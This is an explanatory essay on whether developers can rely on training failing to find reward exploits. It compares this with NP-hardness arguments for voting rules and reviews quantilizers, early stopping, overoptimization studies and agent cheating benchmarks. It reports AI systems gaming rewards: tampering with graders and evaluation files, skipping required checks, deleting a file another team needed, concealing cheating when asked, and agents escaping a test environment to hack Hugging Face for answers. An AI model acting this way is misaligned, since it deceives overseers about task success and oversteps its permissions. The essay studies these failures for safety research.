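Holliday and colleagues treated the failure of trained networks to find profitable ballots as a sign that a voting rule resists manipulation. AI developers reason in much the same way when they trust a system because neither its training nor their tests have turned up a way to exploit its reward. In the form of the 1989 argument, that reasoning runs as follows:

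1. To exploit a proxy reward, training must reach a policy that scores well on the proxy while failing the intended task.
2. Such policies usually exist, but they are hard to find.
3. Training algorithms therefore tend to miss them.
4. A system may therefore behave as intended, although its proxy is hackable in principle.

The arguments about voting and rewards both accept that an exploit exists and rely on nobody finding it. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison, so this section pieces one together from their separate literatures. On most points, the bet on rewards is the weaker one.

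The closest published work is about AI benchmarks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each test dataset as a voter that ranks the competing models. A developer cheats by training a model on some of the datasets, which lifts it to the top of those rankings. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to choose datasets that put the model first overall within a fixed budget, if the leaderboard uses Borda scores or the mean win rate (the average share of rivals that a model beats).

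That hardness matters little for an actual leaderboard. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, so there are only about 16.8 million possible sets of tasks, and a developer who doesn't mind the expense can train on all 24 and skip the search. The better protection is the amount of cheating required, because training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect. Gordienko and colleagues calculated that the median model among 4,507 would need training on 22 of the 24 tasks to rank first by mean win rate, compared with 13 by average score.

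In that study, the cheater is a human developer who picks from a fixed list of datasets, while an AI system in training has no such list.

### A search problem without a theorem

Bartholdi and colleagues could prove a theorem because they defined the manipulator's problem exactly. Most reward exploits cannot be defined this way, because designers can neither write down the true reward that an exploit fails to earn nor list the possible behaviours. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) quotes a warning from Lin, who used to lead the team behind the Qwen models, that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has meaningful access to tools. Each new tool adds behaviours that the designer may not have considered, whereas a voter ranking m candidates always has the same m! rankings to choose from.

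If the designers knew the true reward, exploits would be easy to compute in the setting of the hackability theorems, where the environment has finitely many states and actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, on which each reward is a linear function. Finding the policy with the highest proxy reward is therefore a linear programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Requiring the true reward to stay below a certain level adds one linear constraint, so finding the highest-scoring bad policy takes about as much work as finding the highest-scoring policy overall.

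"Fast" here means polynomial in the number of states, and real environments have far too many states for that to help. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. The number of states may well make exploits hard to find in a realistic environment, but it also makes good behaviour hard to find.

The 1989 voting proposal puts the difficulty only on the manipulator. Training on a proxy reward is seriously different, because a single algorithm searches for whatever scores well, and improvements that help it find good solutions generally help it find exploits too.

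A designer can still make a particular exploit hard. Suppose a grading program gives full marks to anyone who enters a long random password, and it stores only the output of a one-way function of that password. The AI system is very unlikely to recover the password, but it might be able to edit the file where the program records marks. Guessing the password is only one way to cheat the grader, whereas the NP-hardness proof for a voting rule covers every way of filling in a ballot.

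### After the first success

A voter who finds a useful false ballot has solved one instance of the problem. The same ballot may be useless at the next election, when the other votes are different. Someone can write and share a manipulation program, as Conitzer and Sandholm feared, but the program still has to compute a new ballot for each election.

Training reuses an exploit automatically. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimization that moves probability towards outputs that score highest on the proxy while making the true result worse. Suppose that once training has found an exploit, each further round doubles the odds that the system uses it. If those odds start at one in a million, they are even after about 20 rounds. After 30 rounds, the system and every copy of it use the exploit 99.9 percent of the time.

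The reward does not push training to undo this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a verifier, which only checks whether a model has reached the right answer, cannot distinguish an honest answer from one the model got by hacking into an answer key. Learned reward models, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning, can catch many obvious cases, but it is difficult to get them to generalise to cases unlike those they were trained on.

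Repetition does give designers one advantage over election organisers. They are more likely to notice an exploit that a system uses thousands of times than a single false ballot, and they can correct the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process:

1. Train a policy on the proxy reward.
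2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy.
3. Use their preferences to learn a correction, mainly by lowering rewards that the proxy had set too high.
4. Train on the corrected reward and repeat.

In tests with simulated human preferences, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, because correcting a few rewards was often enough.

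Here the designer wants the search for exploits to succeed before deployment. But the method corrects only the exploits its own optimizer finds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these two policies may not be enough, and they add an optional fallback that compares the plausible policies that differ most. A stronger optimizer might still find an exploit that the repair process missed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* describes a "whack-a-mole" pattern, in which each fix tends to lead to new exploits that nobody was monitoring for.

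### Failed searches, partial exploits and hard tasks

A voter who fails to find a manipulation can still vote honestly, which is what the organisers wanted. An optimizer that fails to find an exploit may also fail to learn the task, so training can end with a policy that does badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Even a proof that training would never find an exploit would therefore not show that the system works.

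Partial success also counts for more in training than in voting. A ballot that brings the favoured candidate within one point of victory gains the voter nothing, but many proxy rewards rise a little as the model gets closer to a full exploit. Suppose an exploit consists of ten choices with ten options each. If only the complete exploit raises the score, a searcher may have to try 10 billion combinations. If each correct choice raises the score regardless of the others, the searcher can find them one at a time, in at most 100 tries.

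Some familiar exploits vary in degree like this. An answer can be slightly longer than it needs to be, or slightly more flattering to the user. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* lists both behaviors among those that persist in the most advanced systems. A system can also do most of a task properly and fake the rest.

The harder a task is to do honestly, the larger the share of rewarded attempts that are exploits. Suppose a model finds an exploit in one attempt out of 1,000. On a problem it solves honestly half the time, exploits make up about 0.2 percent of its successes. On a problem it solves honestly only once in 10,000 attempts, they make up about 91 percent. If the verifier accepts both exploits and honest solutions, training on the harder problem mostly teaches the model to cheat. Voters never face this pressure because they don't have to search for an honest ballot.

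### How long a rare exploit stays hidden

Large training runs involve many attempts, so an exploit has to be extremely rare to stay hidden. If an exploit appears with probability p in each of N independent attempts, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An exploit with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts and a 63% chance in a million.

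| Independent attempts | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The same formula limits what a developer can conclude from clean tests. If ten million independent attempts contain no exploits, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the exploit rate is below about 3 in 10 million. A system with that rate would still produce about 300 exploits in a billion uses.

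These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the probability stays the same. Either assumption can fail in a way that keeps the exploit hidden for longer:

- Many attempts may be near copies of one another. If ten million attempts fall into 10,000 groups whose members all do the same thing, there are in effect only 10,000 attempts, and the chance of finding the exploit is about 1 percent.
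- Training runs may differ. Suppose half of them produce a model that tries the exploit twice in a million attempts, and the other half produce a model that never tries it. The average is still one in a million, but a run of ten million attempts has only about a 50 percent chance of finding the exploit.
- A policy may stop exploring as it settles on what already works. If the probability of trying the exploit halves after every million attempts, the chance of ever finding it is about 86 percent, however long training continues.

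Exploration may never reach some exploits. If an exploit takes 20 exact steps, with ten options at each step and no reward until the end, a policy that chooses at random has a one in 10²⁰ chance of completing it on each attempt. Over ten million attempts, the chance of completing it at least once is about one in 10 trillion.

The bet on rewards looks safe in such a case, but only against that particular searcher. If P and NP differ, an NP-hardness proof applies to every fast algorithm, including ones nobody has invented yet, but the one-in-10²⁰ figure applies only to a policy that chooses at random. A model that can read the grading program's source code might work out all 20 steps and complete them on its first attempt.

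### The case against relying on a failed search

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this kind of bet as a primary safety plan. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* sets out the design rule that an artificial general intelligence and its human operators should never come into conflict. For example, if a system isn't ready to act on the internet, its developers could disconnect its computers and hope that it finds no way around this, or they could build a system that would not try to go online even if it had access.

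Arbital recommends making the second option the main plan, and warns against a plan in which "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything". Such a plan works only if the developers have blocked every strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. They might not have thought, for instance, of a program that sends mobile-phone signals by timing its use of memory. Even if the search found nothing, it would waste computing power.

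Disconnecting the computers is still worthwhile as a backup. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but having a shell doesn't make a meltdown acceptable.

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks whether a system would cause harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If so, he argues, its designers should treat that as a bug, even if they strongly expect its search for harmful options to fail. By analogy, NASA would fix rocket software that would crash whenever four planets lined up, even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years. Guesses about what a system cannot discover can guide extra precautions, but its safety should not depend on them. A design closer to passing the test would pause whenever it gained an unexpected capability, or would consider only the kinds of plans that people had approved.

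Both texts concern the plans that a finished system makes, but the argument extends to training, which is also a search that can reach strategies nobody imagined. A system that still maximises a flawed proxy after training is likely to fail the omnipotence test, because with every policy available to it, it would choose the one with the highest proxy reward, however bad that policy was.

Every acceptable voting rule fails a similar test, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a voter who knew everything could sometimes gain by lying. Organisers must accept this because they do not decide what voters want. AI designers have at least some control over what their systems search for, so it is more reasonable to ask them to remove the harmful search itself.

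According to Arbital, nobody knows how to do this reliably. A system built to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee afterwards. If its designers give it the goal of having a shutdown button, it may still have a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If they give it the goal of having the button pressed whenever people want that, it may try to change what people want. A general search for ways to complete a task tends to include smaller searches that the designers would rather not run, and Arbital calls preventing them a major open problem. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues add to the difficulty, because replacing one imperfect reward with another usually leaves the new one hackable too.

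### Quantilizers

Designers can also keep an imperfect proxy and limit how hard the system optimizes it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to do this in a 2016 workshop paper. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected score. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to their original weights.

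A q-quantilizer chooses from only a fraction q of the base distribution, which multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If each action has a hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives limits of 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

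Suppose an exploit makes up one in a million actions in the base distribution and has the highest score. An optimizer that considers every action always picks it. Someone who draws ten million actions at random and keeps the best picks it more than 99.99 percent of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 times, and so does someone who draws only 100 actions and keeps the best. This limit doesn't depend on the system failing to notice the exploit, so it avoids the main weakness that Yudkowsky identifies.

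Taylor also proved that no method can do better without more information. As a comment in the online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* roughly puts it, nothing beats quantilization for raising the reward while limiting the worst-case expected cost if all you know is that the base policy keeps the expected true cost within some bound. This is because all of the hidden cost might lie on whichever action a method favours most relative to the base distribution.

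According to the same comment, developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise them for moving away from the original model. That penalty limits the average departure across all outputs, but it doesn't put the same fixed limit on how much more likely any single output can become.

Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) examines how useful the guarantee is when the base distribution consists of human demonstrations. If the demonstrations' average hidden loss is at most k, a quantilizer's expected true score is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. For example, if the average hidden loss is 1 point and q is 0.1, the expected true score is at most 10 points below the expected proxy score.

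| Method | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all the demonstrations | 50 | 49 |
| Imitate the top tenth | 65 | 55 |
| Imitate the top hundredth | 73 | −27 |

A moderate amount of optimization improves the guarantee in this example, but too much destroys it.

The guarantee also assumes that the proxy never undervalues an action by more than a known amount. Otherwise, large hidden gains in some demonstrations might cancel out large hidden losses in others, and a quantilizer might discard the gains and keep the losses. Carey proved that when hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

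Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The optimizer leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizers on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. Pinball was the only task for which the guarantee held in theory. A shortage of data may have been one problem there, because the top hundredth of 380 recorded games is fewer than four games.

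MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers have trouble with long sequences of actions. If a harmful plan takes ten unusual actions in a row, and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each choice separately, the plan can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps by making an assumption about how costs at different steps are related. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so limiting the search this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

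The method also needs good actions to be common enough in the base distribution. In the earlier example of a hard problem, one attempt in 1,000 was an exploit and one in 10,000 was an honest success. If both get full marks and everything else gets zero, a quantilizer that picks only from the attempts with full marks chooses an exploit 91 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because it allows actions to become about 900 times as likely as in the base distribution.

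It is also unclear how to apply the idea to large systems. Carey's small networks learned by copying the best demonstrations, but a commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues limit the search by ending training before it can lower the true reward. They study Goodhart's law, the pattern in which optimizing an imperfect measure, or proxy, helps at first but eventually does harm. They optimized randomly generated proxies in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward ended up below an earlier peak.

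The explanation uses the polytope of possible visit counts. Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that increases the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. Each turn also makes the proxy increase more slowly, and designers can measure this slowdown.

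Using this as a warning requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's steepest direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the angle between the training direction and the true reward's steepest direction is φ + θ. The true reward can therefore fall only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times the maximum. This threshold is half the maximum rate when θ is 30 degrees and about 17 percent of it when θ is 10 degrees.

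If the rate of increase never goes up again during training, this rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward of any reached along the way. In the experiments, it always prevented the true reward from falling.

The rule often stops training too soon, because it halts as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping mainly when it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward.

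Designers also have to get θ right. If they overestimate the angle, they lose some performance but keep the guarantee, whereas underestimating it may leave the final policy as bad as if they had never stopped early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from direct but possibly expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. An expert who cannot recognise an exploit could make the proxy look more accurate than it is, so training would continue for too long.

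## What happens to reward exploits as optimizers get stronger

Quantilizers and early stopping deliberately limit a search, while most AI development strengthens it through larger models, longer training and more tools. If a system behaves well only because training has not found an exploit, more optimization could find one. Researchers tested this in 2022 in settings where they could measure the true reward, and have since studied the leading language models.

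### Abrupt shifts in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, defined an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search. This range depends on the size of its network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments (road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid), then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. Depending on the environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

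Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. For four of the five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition.

One of these jumps involved self-driving cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

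Suppose 20 cars each have 1,200 metres to go, and one of them is on a ramp. If it merges and all 20 then drive at 24 metres per second, every journey takes 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 can drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed of all 20 cars rises from 24 to 28.5 metres per second. But if the stopped car is still there after ten minutes, the average journey time has risen from 50 seconds to at least 68.

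Other kinds of optimization power had similar effects. Longer training on one Riverraid proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, agents with more precise control of their acceleration got about the same proxy reward as agents with less precise control, but a lower true reward.

More power did not always do harm. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

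The jumps make a clean record unreliable. A developer who tested only networks below the critical size would see no sign of the coming fall, even by extending the trend line. But Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws into these proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

### True reward that rises and then falls

Exploitation can also set in gradually. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring how far the reward model's scores diverge from people's actual preferences would take very many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000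 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the following curves fit the true reward R well:

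- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. Under best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

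For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. If the true reward peaked at n = 100, it would not fall back to its starting level until n was about 5 million, so best-of-n is a fairly weak way to search for exploits. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the true reward under best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

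Random errors in the proxy cannot by themselves explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then comes with half a point of true score on average, so the true score keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have larger or more systematic errors that an optimizer can exploit.

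Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak true reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. This differs from the result of Pan and colleagues, so "stronger" needs a definition. In this experiment, moving further from the starting policy eventually lowered true reward, and using a larger policy did not make the decline worse.

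That comparison covered only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. The design also can't detect answers that fool the 6-billion-parameter model, because it counts them as good.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted them too. Correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

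### Reinforcement learning and language models with tools

Current language models run programs, edit files and carry out long tasks, which gives them many more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. The tasks could be solved honestly, but they also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, finding the answer in a file that was not part of the task, or tampering with the evaluation. A program that the model could not access recomputed the correct result, and fixed rules flagged exploits in the record of the model's actions.

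The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). These intervals are about what 2 and 38 exploits in 275 scored attempts would give. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

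Thaman considers this strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning itself, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training. Even looser comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same pattern, with higher exploitation rates in models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning.

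The table shows six of the models. The harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts but made the honest solution 2 to 10 times as demanding.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
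| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of the tasks, but o3 used exploits in almost one in eight cases, while Opus 4.5 used none. Skill at the tasks therefore does not determine how often a model uses exploits.

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks, where successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. For a model with a rate near zero, such as Opus 4.5, the increase is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance. A measured rate of zero on the standard tasks is therefore poor evidence about the rate on harder ones. Even on the standard tasks, it is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent.

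Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into chains. They stayed low in chains of one or two steps and jumped in chains of five. The fifth step was the first whose result the models could not check, which may have made a shortcut more attractive.

Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of these exploits but would miss the other 28 percent.

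### Hardening the environment

Designers can also close the shortcuts. Thaman's standard environment followed common practice, which often leaves the grading files where the model can read them. In a hardened version, Thaman protected those files, restricted what else the model could read, verified each step and randomised the intermediate results.

Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, a reduction of 88 percent. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, going from 83.2 percent to 82.8 percent. Protecting the evaluation alone cut exploits by 41.5 percent, and restricting file access alone cut them by 36.9 percent. If those two measures worked independently, together they would remove about 63 percent of exploits, so the other measures probably helped too.

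This is a large gain with little downside, and it does not depend on a model failing to notice a remaining shortcut. But hardening closes only the exploits that designers know about or happen to block. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. The measured rates are also minimums, because the detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 exploits in a million tasks.

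MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that reward exploits are already getting more sophisticated. It cites several sources that describe models reasoning explicitly about how to get a good score and using exploits with more steps.

### A threshold with model size

Thaman tested finished models, whereas Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained their own so they could watch exploitation develop. They used reinforcement learning to teach the models to solve programming problems, and the proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed. These tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured the true reward.

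Beigi and colleagues also measured whether a model understood the loopholes. They showed it a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. For each program, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. They counted the model as fully understanding a program if two other language models gave high marks to all three answers.

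| Size of model (parameters) | Exploits it fully understood | Exploits among its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but with only three model sizes, it could just as well be a steep but smooth rise. All the models had the same training budget, so the smallest might have found the loopholes with more training. The figures for 7 billion parameters also match those for a model without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), while the 14-billion model had it. Instruction tuning raised understanding in all three model families where Beigi and colleagues tested it, so size alone may not explain the difference between the two larger models.

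The largest of these models understood the exploits well before it used them regularly. It began to judge correctness reliably around training step 27, to predict what the tests would accept around step 47, and to explain the loopholes around step 103. Exploits did not make up a steady quarter of its solutions until about step 164. The true reward, the share of its solutions that passed the complete tests, peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and later fell to 12 percent, while the proxy reward climbed to 86 percent.

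How well the model understood the loopholes also helped predict how often it would later exploit them. Some saved versions of the model exploited the tests in less than 5 percent of their solutions but understood the loopholes well. Twenty steps later, their exploit rate averaged 37 percent. Versions that started with exploit rates of 15 to 30 percent but understood the loopholes poorly averaged only 25 percent. A model with a low exploit rate can therefore be about to exploit the tests much more often.

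Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward at step 180, when exploits made up 40 percent of solutions. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to whichever one was left and, within 60 steps, used it in 49 to 61 percent of its solutions.

Switching to the true reward cut exploits to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the model still understood about 73 percent of the example exploits. When the flawed tests were brought back after 80 steps, exploits took 22 steps to return to a quarter of all solutions, compared with 164 the first time.

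Understanding may be only part of the reason the model returned to exploits so quickly. It was still using them in 3 percent of its solutions, so training had something to reinforce straight away. If each step had doubled the odds of an exploit, going from 3 to 25 percent would have taken about four steps. Either way, the model's good behaviour under a correct reward did not mean it had lost the ability to cheat.

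### Unable to cheat or declining to

A low exploit rate can have two quite different causes. A model may fail to find an exploit, or it may find one and not use it. As a rough approximation, the exploit rate is the probability of finding an exploit times the probability of using it once found. Consider two models that each cheat in 0.8 percent of runs:

- One finds an exploit in 0.8 percent of runs and always uses it. If a stronger version found an exploit every time, it would cheat in every run.
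- The other finds an exploit in 80 percent of runs and uses 1 percent of those it finds. If a stronger version found one every time, it would cheat in 1 percent of runs.

The 1989 voting proposal relies only on manipulators being unable to find a useful ballot, even if they are willing to use one. The difference between ability and willingness matters for AI systems because greater optimization power mainly makes them better at finding exploits. Whether it also changes their willingness to cheat depends on how developers train them.

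The latest figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's cheating test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

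Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. Some of the results below come from two news reports, one by Faisal and one by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
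| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Faisal |

These figures, like Thaman's, measure how often models used shortcuts when an honest solution was available, which Thaman calls propensity. Neither test shows how often a model noticed a shortcut but did not use it.

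Other evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is not due only to a lack of skill. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. A system that can do this could probably find many of the shortcuts in an ordinary office task. But breaking into networks is a different skill from noticing a flaw in a grading scheme, and nobody has published a direct measurement of how often GPT-6.2 Astra notices an exploit and doesn't use it.

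If the best models mostly decline to cheat, their developers are relying on that tendency rather than on the difficulty of finding exploits. This has one advantage, which is that the tendency need not fail when models get better at finding exploits. But it varies a great deal with the situation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Newer models are not always better behaved. In simulations described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, again with safeguards off.

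At least one such case occurred outside a simulation. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A weaker system could not have escaped the test environment, so in this case greater skill gave the agents another way to cheat.

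Other agents also affect how often a model cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated when the cheat they saw had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still cheated.

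Seeing a cheat both reveals the exploit and suggests that using it is normal, so these results don't separate agents' ability to cheat from their willingness. Another of Vaid's experiments separates the two somewhat better by moving agents to a new problem, where they had no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. The example had done more than teach them one particular exploit, although it may also have taught them what kind of flaw to look for.

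Testers could get a cleaner measurement by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable exploits to a standard set of programming tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. Testers could also point out the exploit to one group of agents and leave another group to find it. If both groups rarely cheated, the agents would be declining to use the exploit. If only the informed group cheated often, the other group would have missed it.

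### Why a ranking of models does not show the effect of scale

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns against drawing a general conclusion about scale from differences between models. Models that differ in size usually also differ in training, architecture and instructions, and researchers often test them on different tasks. Any of these differences could explain a gap in exploit rates. The same caution applies to the DeepSeek comparison, which seems to show that stronger optimization brings more cheating, and to Gray Swan's ranking, which seems to show that the newest models have largely stopped cheating.

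Their warning applies to decreases in cheating as well as increases. Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google may have changed the training data, the reward and the safety training between the two. The survey treats the DeepSeek result as suggestive evidence about one family of models, and recommends that anyone citing the ratio between the two rates also report the rates and describe the tasks.

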